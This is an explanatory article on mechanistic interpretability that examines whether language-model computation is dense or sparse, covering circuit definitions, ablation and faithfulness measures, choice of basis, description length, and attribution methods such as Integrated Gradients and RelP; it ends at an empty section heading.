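# How to tell whether a neural network's computation is dense or only looks dense under the chosen analysis

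## Circuits, ablation and what gets counted

Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) reported in *Sparse or Dense?* that large language models generally compute densely, meaning that a typical prediction uses a large part of the network. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about a hundred neurons are enough to control a model's behavior on a standard grammatical task.

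Both groups work in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal parts of trained networks to find out how they produce their outputs. Researchers in this field often pick one narrow behaviour, such as choosing between "is" and "are", and look for the part of the network that produces it. If a small part is enough, they call the computation sparse. If the behaviour needs most of the network, they call the computation dense. Whether the two results contradict each other depends on what each group counted.

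### The transformer as a graph

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. Most current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave a description of the transformer that later work on circuits relies heavily on.

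The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which becomes the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds its result back in. At any depth the stream is therefore a running sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. In the notation of Arora and colleagues:

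r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

Here r⁽ⁱ⁾ is the stream after layer i, and a⁽ⁱ⁾ and m⁽ⁱ⁾ are the outputs of the layer's attention block and MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward block). After the last layer, the model computes the logits from the stream.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention block has several heads that run in parallel. Each head assigns a weight to each position in the text so far, takes a weighted mix of information from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Because the heads' outputs add up, an analyst can treat each head as a separate part.

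The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the width of the stream. The numbers in the longer list are the neurons, typically about four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Pythia-1b, an open model common in this literature, has 16 layers, each with 8 heads and 8,192 MLP neurons, for a total of 128 heads and 131,072 neurons.

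The running sum lets researchers draw all this as a graph. The input to a late head is a sum with one term for each earlier part, and an experimenter can change one term while leaving the others alone. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual graph, in which the units (or nodes) are attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge runs from one unit to a later unit that reads its output from the stream. Edges soon outnumber units. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, has 144 heads and 9,504 connections from a head in one layer to a head in a later one, not counting connections to or from MLPs.

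Other published studies define the graph differently. Arora and colleagues take single MLP neurons as units and count the same neuron at two token positions as two units. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, use individual neurons and channels as nodes and every nonzero weight as an edge. Kervadec and colleagues instead treat the operations of heads and MLPs as edges, with the token vectors at each depth as nodes. A figure such as "200 units" or "5% of the edges" means little unless the reader knows which graph it refers to.

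A circuit is the subgraph of units or edges that an analyst holds responsible for some behaviour. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that the circuit one finds depends on how one defines the graph, selects the edges and scores the result, and they include this dependence in their definition of a circuit.

### Two tasks

In indirect object identification, or IOI, the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A simple way to solve the task is to collect the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one left over. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small does it. They measured the logit difference, which is the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. Over 100,000 generated sentences, the average difference was 3.56, and the right name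 scored higher 99.3% of the time. The circuit they found contains 26 attention heads, which is 18% of the model's heads. Wang and colleagues counted each head separately at each token position, which makes the circuit 1.1% of the total.

Subject-verb agreement is the other task. After "The key to the cabinet" a model should prefer "is", and after "The keys to the cabinet" it should prefer "are". According to Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), who use this pair in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, even the smallest circuit for the task has to register whether the subject is singular or plural, carry that information to the verb's position, and favour the matching form there. The noun next to the verb, "cabinet", is singular in both prompts, so it doesn't indicate which form is correct. The prompts differ in a single token, so any difference in the model's output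 must come from the subject's number.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in four versions of the subject-verb agreement task. In the first, the verb comes directly after the subject ("The parents"). In the second, a prepositional phrase separates them ("The secretaries near the cars"). The other two use a relative clause. The next verb agrees with "athlete" after "The athlete that the managers like", but with "managers" after "The athlete that the managers". Arora and colleagues tested their neuron circuits on the same four versions.

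### Ablation, faithfulness and completeness

To test whether a circuit is sufficient, an experimenter ablates everything outside it, replacing each outside unit's output with an uninformative value, and runs the network. The crudest value is zero. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on a unit's average output as a constant. They used that average instead, a method known as mean ablation. For IOI, they averaged over sentences built from the same templates but with three unrelated names. This average preserves the fact that a name stands at a given position, but not which name it is or whether it occurs twice. Another option is patching, which substitutes the unit's output on a contrasting input, such as the "keys" sentence in place of the "key" sentence.

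Faithfulness is the score of what remains, placed on a scale between two reference runs. Marks and colleagues write it as:

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the measure of the behaviour, such as the logit difference, averaged over the test inputs. m(M) is the full model's score, m(C) is the circuit's score with everything else ablated, and m(∅) is the score with every unit ablated. The full model gets 1 on this scale and the fully ablated model gets 0.

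The IOI circuit, for example, scores 3.10 and the full model scores 3.56. Wang and colleagues report the ratio, 3.10 / 3.56, as 87% of the model's performance. If the fully ablated model still favoured the right name by 0.56 (an invented number), the normalised faithfulness would be (3.10 − 0.56) / (3.56 − 0.56) = 2.54 / 3.00, or about 85%. Normalising subtracts the preference that remains when every unit is ablated. The normalised score can also exceed 1, because Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that push against the right name, and a circuit without those heads could outscore the whole model.

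A faithful circuit may still be only part of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that combines two identical circuits with an OR, so either can produce the answer alone. Each circuit is perfectly faithful but leaves out half of the mechanism. A completeness test removes the circuit and checks whether the rest of the model still produces the behaviour. Marks and colleagues measure this with the formula above, replacing C with everything outside the circuit. The ideal score is 0, because none of the behaviour should survive. In the imagined model, removing one of the two circuits gives a score of 1, the worst possible result unless the removal improves the behaviour.

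GPT-2 small has some of this character. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They therefore set a stricter condition for completeness than the single score of Marks and colleagues. The circuit and the full model should score about the same after any subset of the circuit is removed from both. Their circuit met this condition when they removed subsets at random or by type of head, but failed it when they searched for the most damaging subsets. The gap between circuit and model then reached 3.09, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56.

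Some studies report necessity and sufficiency instead, and sufficiency is easily mistaken for faithfulness. Yao and colleagues found an agreement circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head in pythia-1b. The full model prefers the correct verb form by an average log-probability difference of 3.48. Mean-ablating only the circuit reduces this to 0.76, so the circuit is (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78% necessary, a measure similar to completeness. To test sufficiency, they keep the whole network running and replace only the circuit's activations with those from the other sentence of the pair. The preference moves from +3.48 to −2.29. A full reversal would be −3.48, so the circuit is 83% sufficient.

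This test differs from faithfulness because it ablates nothing outside the circuit. It shows that the circuit can steer the verb, but not how well the circuit would work alone. Yao and colleagues chose it because "everything else" is hard to define when testing single components. They describe the circuit as one route for the number information rather than the complete mechanism, since a second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry part of the signal.

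### Four things called sparsity

The word "sparse" covers at least four properties of a network, and a model can have one of them without the others.

Weight sparsity means that most entries in the weight matrices are zero, and it is fixed once the model is trained. Activation sparsity means that most neurons output zero for most tokens, though which neurons do so changes with the input. *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) draws this distinction. Activation sparsity is considerable in models whose nonlinear function turns negative numbers into zeros. In Nemotron-H-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model of this kind, about 93% of the feed-forward activations are zero on average, according to *BitSparse* (2026). In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) raised the share above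 99% by adding a mild penalty on activations during training, with negligible loss of downstream performance. Many recent models use smoother functions that seldom give an exact zero, and Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) note in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* that methods relying on exact zeros do not apply directly to such models.

The number of units a behaviour needs can differ from the number that are active. A neuron may be active on every sentence about keys and cabinets but take the same value whether the subject is singular or plural. Mean ablation of that neuron changes nothing, so it is left out of the agreement circuit. Conversely, if each sentence activates its own small set of neurons, a circuit that covers a thousand different sentences may need a great many neurons. Marks and colleagues report that fewer than 100 units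 explain most of the agreement behaviour in the small model pythia-70m. That is the number of units needed, and the units are features that a separately trained model extracts from the activations. With neurons as the units, explaining just half of the behaviour took about 1,500.

The remaining property is the number of connections between units. Twenty units in one layer can feed twenty in the next through 400 edges or through 20. Both arrangements have 40 units, but the one with 20 edges would be far easier for a person to follow.

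Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, and all four figures are available for these models. In the sparsest, about 1 in 1,000 weights and 1 in 4 activations are nonzero. One circuit, which closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its main components have 41 edges in total to the rest of the network, so most of their connections play no part in this task. The properties influence one another. At equal pretraining loss, circuits in a weight-sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than in an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues note that mixture-of-experts models, which run only a few of their sub-networks on each token, still have dense weights, because almost all of the weights are nonzero.

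The disagreement over whether language models compute densely is about how many units a behaviour needs and how many connections there are between those units. From here on, "sparse" and "dense" refer to these two counts.

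## Stating a density claim that could be tested

Someone who calls a computation dense is making a claim about a minimum, namely that no small part of the network is enough for the behaviour. Written as a function, the minimum is

K(D, a, m, ε, X) = size of the smallest circuit in D whose error is at most ε

Here D is the decomposition, which fixes both the basis and the granularity. The other arguments are the ablation a, the measure m that compares the circuit's output with the full network's, the tolerance ε, and the set of inputs X. The search method is not an argument because it can't change the minimum size, K. But a search may miss the smallest circuit, so the size a study reports depends on the search method and is an upper bound on K.

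The sentence "the network is dense" specifies none of the five arguments, so it is neither true nor false until someone fills them in or states which range of values it covers. Changing even one argument can greatly change the result. When Arora and colleagues changed only D, circuits of MLP neurons for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from coordinates of the MLP's output vector. Kervadec and colleagues varied the tolerance. In OLMo2-7B, 30% of the edges were enough on average to keep the most likely next token, but closely matching the model's whole probability distribution took nearly all of them.

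A study can also average over an argument instead of fixing it, as Kervadec and colleagues do with the tolerance. They record the error ε(s) that remains when the network keeps a fraction s of its edges, and define density as the area under that curve:

ρ = ∫₀¹ ε(s) ds

If the error never rises as edges are added back, this area equals the fraction of edges needed to meet a tolerance, averaged over all tolerances from 0 to 1. A network whose error fell in a straight line from 1 to 0 would score 0.5, and the 13 models in the study typically scored near the middle of the scale. The average gives equal weight to tolerances of 0.05 and 0.9, even though the output is almost entirely wrong at 0.9.

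### What one circuit can refute

Most readers will take "language models compute densely" as a statement about the models and not about one way of dividing them up. On that reading it covers many decompositions at once:

- General density: for every admissible D, the smallest faithful circuit is large.
- General sparsity: for some admissible D, the smallest faithful circuit is small.

Leaving aside what "admissible" means, one small faithful circuit in any admissible decomposition refutes the claim that the computation is dense in general. A large circuit in one decomposition shows only that the computation is not sparse in that decomposition, and only if the search missed no smaller faithful circuit.

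An imperfect search weakens a density claim more than a sparsity claim. Yao and colleagues do not guarantee that their agreement circuit is the sparsest possible, but it has about 1/6000 of the MLP neurons in the part of the network they started from, and a better search could only make it smaller. Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge that a better way of choosing edges might give lower densities, which could change their conclusion.

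A counterexample also has to match the claim's other arguments. Arora and colleagues reached nearly perfect faithfulness on agreement sentences with about 200 neurons. This is evidence against the claim that agreement needs most of the MLP neurons when the measure is the logit difference and the other neurons are set to their mean values. It isn't evidence against a claim about reproducing the full next-word distribution on Wikipedia text.

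The word "large" is also a problem, whether it means a large share of the units or a large number of them. An analyst can shrink every circuit's share by adding a million units that do nothing, and can lower the number by merging units until few remain.

### Why "every decomposition" is too strong

If D can include any decomposition, general density is false of every network, because an analyst can treat the whole network as one unit. The circuit then has one unit and is perfectly faithful. Nobody would accept this as a discovery of sparsity, but it is a counterexample to a density claim about "every decomposition".

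Re-encoding raises a subtler problem, which philosophers discussed long before anyone applied it to neural networks. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) quotes Hilary Putnam's theorem that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton that has no inputs or outputs, and John Searle's thesis that any sufficiently complex object implements any program under some description. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), philosophers presumed that stricter demands on what counts as implementation, such as a match in cause and effect, would block these arguments.

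Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed that a causal test alone does not block them. Their test comes from causal abstraction, a framework in which a network implements an algorithm if changing part of the network has the same effect as changing the matching variable in the algorithm. An algorithm for indirect object identification might use one variable, whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, to pick the answer. To look for this variable, an experimenter runs the network on one sentence, swaps in the variable's supposed value from another sentence, and checks whether the network now gives the name the algorithm would give. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which it does.

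The variable need not sit in particular neurons. The experimenter first applies an alignment map φ, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations as an equally long list of new numbers. The swap takes place among the new numbers, and the inverse of φ turns the result back into activations. Researchers usually restrict φ to rotations or other linear maps. Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ may be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task passes the test on every network that solves the task, under these assumptions:

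- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.

The proof uses φ much like a lookup table. No two inputs share their activations, so φ can identify the input from its activations, compute the algorithm's variable for that input, and write it into one coordinate, while the remaining coordinates preserve everything else. After a swap, the inverse of φ has to return activations that lead to the algorithm's answer. Such activations exist by assumption, and φ can be chosen so that its inverse returns them. The network supplies only distinct activations for each input and activations that produce each output, and φ does the remaining computation.

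In this construction each variable takes up a single coordinate, so the size of the circuit depends on the algorithm the analyst chooses, regardless of what the network does. If unrestricted maps count as decompositions, every network that meets the assumptions has a tiny circuit for every task it solves.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using invertible neural networks as φ, on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. On indirect object identification, the accuracy reached 100% for randomly initialized models. Those models can't do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them. An eight-layer φ also gave nearly perfect accuracy throughout the training of the 410-million-parameter model, which only started to learn the task around step 3,000.

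Another experiment used a small network trained to compute "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" by first working out the two bracketed parts, so its algorithm was known in advance. The network was then tested for this algorithm and for an equivalent one, "Q and (P or R)". With linear maps, the algorithm it was trained to use scored perfectly and the other scored about 75%, but the gap almost disappeared with non-linear maps.

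### Conditions for an admissible decomposition

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* defines implementation relative to a class of permitted translations. A density claim also needs such a class, in this case of maps from activations to units. Four conditions seem reasonable: the analyst fixes the class before seeing any circuit sizes, the units reproduce the network's behaviour on the whole input distribution, the map stays below a stated complexity, and the circuit's size includes the length of the decomposition's description.

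An analyst who fixes the class of decompositions in advance can still search within it. A counterexample found after a long search counts, provided the analyst scores it on fresh inputs. But the analyst can't widen the class after seeing disappointing first results.

Measuring accuracy on the whole input distribution guards against φ memorising its training data. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the indirect-object experiment with different names for training and testing φ, they could no longer align the algorithm with the untrained network, but accuracy on the trained network stayed perfect. In a test of another algorithm, φ's accuracy on its own training data was above 99% with 1,000 examples but no more than 55% with 1.28 million.

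The units also have to cover every layer. In the last layer, a single direction carries nearly all the information about whether the model prefers "is" or "are", because the model computes both logits from that layer. A circuit consisting of only that direction would be faithful, but only because it leaves all the earlier layers intact.

A limit on complexity would have caught the error in the experiment with P, Q and R, where linear maps distinguished the two algorithms. But it may also exclude structure that the network uses. Sutter and colleagues point to work that found days of the week arranged on a circle and numbers on a helix. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* replies, in effect, that no one had yet shown a pretrained large language model to store a causal variable non-linearly.

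Linear maps can also make an unused feature appear to control a model's output. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with one extra neuron that records the subject's gender and has no outgoing connections. To illustrate with invented values, suppose this neuron is −2 for "man" and +2 for "woman", while another direction, which controls the verb, is −1 for singular and +1 for plural. An analyst picks an axis at 45° between the two and replaces a "man" sentence's value along it with the value from a "woman" sentence. This adds 2 to both the gender and grammatical number values. Grammatical number goes from −1 to +1, so the model writes "are" after "The man next to the counter". Gender now appears to control the verb, although the gender neuron affects nothing. The paper also reports such features in real models, for syntactic agreement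 and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

Comparing the supposed feature with the unaltered network's outputs would expose the gender case, because the network outputs "is" after "The woman next to the counter". It wouldn't expose an inert neuron that encoded grammatical number. A small circuit that passes swap tests is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, even under a linear limit.

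These conditions still allow an analyst to treat the whole network as a single unit. The analyst can fix that decomposition in advance, and it is perfectly accurate and involves no re-encoding. Ruling it out requires a penalty for description length, because describing the one unit means describing the entire network.

### Paying for the dictionary

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending a layer's activations to someone who doesn't have them. The message has two parts:

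description length = bits for the codes + bits for the decoder

The codes list the active units on each input and how strongly each is active. The decoder is the dictionary that turns codes back into activations. If L₀ units out of N are active, the code for one input takes at most about L₀ × (B + log₂ N) bits, where B is the number of bits per value and log₂ N is the cost of naming a unit. For a circuit C in a decomposition D, the corresponding sum is

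L(D, C) = L(D) + L(C given D) + L(remaining errors)

Here L is length in bits. The last term is the length of the corrections that turn the circuit's outputs into the network's, so an unfaithful circuit can't achieve the shortest total length merely by being small.

Take an invented layer of 10 neurons, 1,024 inputs and 8 bits per value, and compare three ways of writing down its activations.

| Units | Active per input | Bits for codes | Bits for dictionary | Total |
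|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 10 neurons | 10 | 81,920 | 0 | 81,920 |
| One dictionary entry per input | 1 | 10,240 | 81,920 | 92,160 |
| 16 reusable directions | 2 | 24,576 | 1,280 | 25,856 |

The dictionary with one entry per input has the fewest active units, but it needs the most bits because the activations have only moved from the codes into the dictionary. The 16 directions need the fewest bits if they reproduce the activations with two active at a time, which depends on the network.

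Ayonrinde and colleagues made a similar comparison for layer 8 of GPT-2, without counting the bits needed to describe the dictionaries. A sparse autoencoder, a type of learned dictionary, had 65 of its 25,000 features active and needed 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 activations directly needed 5,376. For a dictionary with an entry for every possible 128-token text, they give 13,993 bits. That figure looks like a slip, because it is 7 bits per value multiplied by the 1,999 bits that name an entry, whereas their formula adds the two and gives 2,006. Even with the corrected figure, this code, the sparsest of the three, needs more bits than the autoencoder's, though the comparison favors the autoencoder because it recovers only 93% of the variance.

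A dictionary's size is negligible when averaged over a large body of text, but not over the few hundred sentences used to test a circuit. The GPT-2 dictionary contains 25,000 × 768 = 19.2 million numbers, or 153.6 million bits at 8 bits each. It saves 3,971 bits per token, so the total savings match its size after about 39,000 tokens. Arora and colleagues selected each agreement circuit from 300 pairs of short sentences, which come to a few thousand tokens. If a dictionary serves many behaviours, its bits can be divided among them, but if it was built for a single behaviour, all its bits should count towards the description of that behaviour.

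Splitting features can also lower the number of active features without shortening the description. Suppose two independent properties are each present half the time. With one feature for each, an average of 1 feature is active and the description takes 2 bits. Adding a third feature for "both at once", which replaces the other two whenever both properties are present, lowers the average to 0.75. But if each feature is coded separately, the description grows to about 2.4 bits.

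A density claim is about a network's computation, which an encoding of its activations leaves out. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) comes closer by applying the same principle, minimum description length, to the weights. It defines a network's mechanisms as the set of parameter components that minimises the description length of the network's behaviour per data point.

### Whether the list is just another choice

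A sceptic can object that these conditions still depend on arbitrary choices. Someone has to set the limit on complexity and the number of bits per value, and different settings could change a network's classification from dense to sparse. In their 2025 paper, Sutter and colleagues saw no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy, and recommended deciding case by case.

No list of conditions is neutral, but we can choose one based on the purpose of the claim. For example, units that exist only after a rotation are no use to an engineer who wants to delete neurons, but they may be enough for a researcher who wants to monitor a concept.

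The classes are also nested, since rotations include leaving the neurons as they are and invertible linear maps include rotations. A density claim is stronger for a larger class because it has to hold for more decompositions, while a sparsity claim is stronger for a smaller one. Researchers who disagree about which class to allow can still report the smallest circuit they found in each. If agreement needed thousands of neurons but only three directions after a rotation, they could accept both numbers and disagree only about whether rotations should be allowed.

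## Choosing the basis

A rotation can change the size of a circuit without changing what the network computes. For example, a layer that replaces each of four numbers with the average of all four has the matrix A below. H is the normalised Hadamard matrix, a rotation whose entries are all 1/2 or −1/2.

```
     1/4  1/4  1/4  1/4           1/2   1/2   1/2   1/2
A =  1/4  1/4  1/4  1/4      H =  1/2  −1/2   1/2  −1/2
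     1/4  1/4  1/4  1/4           1/2   1/2  −1/2  −1/2
     1/4  1/4  1/4  1/4           1/2  −1/2  −1/2   1/2
```

All 16 entries of A equal 1/4, so every output depends equally on every input. An analyst working in these coordinates can't remove any connection without changing an output, and would have to call the layer completely dense. To write the same layer in rotated coordinates, the analyst computes HAHᵀ, where Hᵀ undoes the rotation:

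```
        1  0  0  0
HAHᵀ =  0  0  0  0
        0  0  0  0
        0  0  0  0
```

Only one connection is left in the rotated coordinates. It preserves the first coordinate, which is half the sum of the inputs, and the layer uses nothing else about them. For example, the input (4, 0, 2, 2) becomes (4, 2, 0, 2) in the rotated coordinates. The layer keeps the first number and sets the others to zero. Rotating (4, 0, 0, 0) back gives (2, 2, 2, 2), the average in every position.

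Changing the basis can't reduce the number of connections in a purely linear layer below the layer's rank (the number of independent directions it passes on), because a matrix always has at least as many nonzero entries as its rank. An analyst can always reach this minimum by choosing one rotation for the inputs and another for the outputs. The averaging layer has rank 1, so one connection is enough. A layer that copies its four inputs unchanged has rank 4, so it needs at least four connections in any basis.

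### Why neurons are a privileged basis

Transformers also contain nonlinear functions, which restrict this freedom. ReLU, a common one, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45° before applying ReLU gives (√2, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Applying ReLU in the rotated coordinates therefore computes a different function. To get the original function in the new coordinates, the analyst has to undo the rotation, apply ReLU and rotate again. Each new output then depends on both inputs instead of one, so a rotation that simplifies the matrices can complicate the nonlinearity between them.

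Any function that acts on each coordinate separately makes the neurons a privileged basis, meaning one that the architecture singles out. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), an MLP's nonlinearity makes individual neurons more likely to be meaningful on their own. Without a nonlinearity, the MLP's internal representation can rotate freely, according to *AERO* (2024).

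*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested this explanation experimentally. If the nonlinearity is what makes neurons special, a nonlinearity built around other directions should make those directions special instead. In networks with such nonlinearities, the activations clustered around the new directions rather than around the neurons.

No nonlinear function acts separately on each coordinate of the residual stream. Rotating the whole stream, and adjusting every matrix that writes to it or reads from it to match, would leave the model's predictions unchanged. In line with this, *Contravariance Theory* (2026) derives privileged axes for the MLP and attention branches of a transformer but not for the stream. The stream's coordinates aren't entirely arbitrary, though. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) found similar patterns of response along individual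 stream coordinates in independently trained language models. It suggests that a coordinate may get its pattern from a few MLP neurons that write to it strongly, but leaves this question to future work.

A privileged basis is a good place to look for sparse circuits, but training may still spread a behaviour over many neurons, and experiments are needed to tell whether it has.

### Neurons compared with MLP outputs

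Arora and colleagues ran this experiment on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, using the four sets of subject-verb agreement sentences described earlier. For each set, they scored every unit on 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural. They kept the k highest-scoring units, mean-ablated the rest, and measured the logit difference on 40 held-out pairs. They repeated this for different values of k and different kinds of unit.

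The MLP has two sets of coordinates, its neuron activations and the outputs it adds to the residual stream. Earlier circuit studies had generally used the outputs as the neuron baseline when comparing with learned features. Using activations instead gave the hundredfold reduction in circuit size mentioned earlier, even though each layer has more activations (14,336) than output coordinates (4,096) to choose from.

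The second matrix explains much of the difference. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the output, scaled by the neuron's activation, and that vector is generally nonzero in nearly all 4,096 coordinates. Keeping one neuron's contribution intact therefore takes one unit in the activation basis but thousands in the output basis, much as in the averaging layer. Consistent with this, Arora and colleagues found that activation scores were more widely spread, with more outliers, so fewer units added up to the same total effect. High-scoring activations also came from layers throughout the model, while high-scoring outputs were concentrated in the last two layers.

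Each of these comparisons ablates only one kind of unit. When the units are MLP neurons, all the attention heads keep running, so a circuit of 200 neurons consists of those neurons plus all the heads.

### Integrated Gradients and RelP

The factor of 100 comes from circuits that Arora and colleagues selected with Integrated Gradients (IG). With IG, circuits made of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the learned dictionaries introduced earlier. The remaining gap closed when the researchers changed how they scored the units.

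The most direct way to score a unit is to patch in its value from the other sentence of the pair and measure the change in the logit difference. This requires a separate run for every unit, which takes too much compute when there are hundreds of thousands of them. A gradient needs much less, because a single backward pass gives the slope of the logit difference with respect to every unit. Multiplying a unit's slope by the change in its value estimates the effect of patching it.

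The estimate can be badly wrong when the effect levels off. Suppose that a unit has value 0 on one sentence and 4 on the other, and that the logit difference m rises one for one with the unit until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. The true effect is 1, but the slope at 4 is zero, so the estimate is also zero. IG avoids this by averaging the slope along the way:

IG score = (v − v′) × average of ∂m/∂v between v′ and v

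Here v is the unit's value on the original sentence and v′ its value on the other one. The slope is 1 for a quarter of the way and 0 for the rest, so the score is 4 × 1/4 = 1, which is correct. In practice, the slope is averaged over a limited number of points. Arora and colleagues used ten, each of which requires a backward pass. In the example, ten evenly spaced points (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, ..., 4) include only two on the rising part, so the score is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8.

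RelP, short for relevance patching, needs only one backward pass. It replaces each nonlinear step with a straight-line approximation that gives the same output on the current input, and then takes the ordinary gradient:

RelP score = (v − v′) × ∂m/∂v in the linearised model

In the example, the straight line from zero to (4, 1) has a slope of 1/4, so the score is again 4 × 1/4 = 1. RelP isn't always better than IG. If the unit's value on the other sentence were 2 instead of 0, the true effect would be zero, and IG would correctly give zero while RelP would give 2 × 1/4 = 0.5.

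Arora and colleagues linearise three operations in Llama by holding constant the divisor in each normalisation step, the attention weights, and the part of the MLP's nonlinear function that scales its input. Because the attention weights are frozen, the credit assigned to a neuron excludes any effect it has on where a head attends.

Llama's MLPs need one more correction because each neuron multiplies two linear functions of the layer's input. If their values are 3 and 2, the neuron's activation is 6, but the gradient method assigns a score of 6 to each factor, for a total of 12. Arora and colleagues therefore halve the gradient at each such product. The scores then add up to the same total in every layer, a principle that *RelP* (2025) takes from an older method, layer-wise relevance propagation.

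The nearly faithful circuits of about 200 neurons mentioned earlier came from RelP. They were also nearly complete, and comparable to circuits of SAE features. The model has 458,752 neurons at each token position, so 200 neurons would be less than 0.05% of the total even in a one-token sentence. RelP also improved the circuits of MLP outputs and, slightly, those of SAEs trained on MLP outputs.

The true minimum K doesn't depend on the search, so at least part of the gap between neurons and SAE features under IG came from the scoring method. The linearised model can't inflate the results, because Arora and colleagues use it only to choose units, then test every circuit on the original network.

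RelP's advantage is less clear on a separate benchmark that uses attention heads and whole MLPs as units. Its average error there over five tasks is 0.08, the same as that of a simpler gradient method, though Arora and colleagues call RelP the best method on that benchmark.

### How far the result extends

The ranking of the bases stayed the same across several changes of method and model. Arora and colleagues scored units without paired sentences, using zero as the comparison value, and neurons again gave much smaller circuits than the alternatives. In an appendix, they repeated the unpaired test with zero ablation instead of mean ablation and got the same overall result. In Gemma 2 2B, activation circuits were again about 100 times smaller than output circuits, and they came close to SAE circuits whether the SAEs had about 16,000 or 65,000 features. Gemma 2 9B showed the same pattern. All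 of these replications use subject-verb agreement, so they are better evidence that the ranking holds across models and settings than that it holds for other behaviours.

The selected neurons also make some sense individually. In a 500-unit circuit for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", the important units at the subject and the preposition were mostly middle-layer neurons that respond to whether a noun is singular or plural. One in layer 17 fires on plural nouns in several languages. At the last word before the verb, the important neurons were in late layers and respond to verb forms.

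The connections between the neurons look much less sparse. Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and scored the edges between them with a version of RelP that counts only direct effects. Keeping about 100,000 edges gave a faithfulness of over 80%. They describe this as 10% of the candidate edges, but they also say there are at most 500,000 candidates, which would make it at least 20%, so either the percentage or one of the counts must be wrong. By the stated counts, each neuron has an average of about 100 incoming and 100 outgoing edges, so this circuit would hardly be sparse under the edge-based definition that some studies use.

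Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the model answers questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. For that question, they found 257 high-scoring neurons and sorted 23 with meaningful descriptions into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer. In most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital. As with the agreement circuit of Yao and colleagues, these results show that a few neurons can steer the answer, but do not show that those neurons could produce it alone.

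The main limitation Arora and colleagues acknowledge is that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret. They call for principled ways to group neurons and better automatic descriptions of what they do. They also note that their code uses the hardware inefficiently because it computes gradients in a series of separate calls.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) gives a more mixed picture of the neuron basis. It compares transcoders, which are models trained to imitate an MLP with a few active features, with MLPs that keep only the most active neurons for each token, typically about 50 per layer. Removing the other neurons in Gemma 3 4B worked badly. After a linear map was trained to correct the MLP's output, the remaining neurons preserved the model's predictions better than the transcoders did, although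 they still reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. This result depends on the trained map, so it doesn't show that the neurons are enough on their own.

The advantage also depended on depth and concept. In late layers, more than half of all transcoder feature activations came from features that closely matched a single neuron, but in the early layers of Gemma 3 4B almost none did. For 75.6% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on the intended phrase in its strongest example, while the best neuron almost never did. A basis that gives small circuits for agreement may therefore give large ones for a behaviour that depends on recognising specific phrases.

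### Modular addition and the Fourier basis

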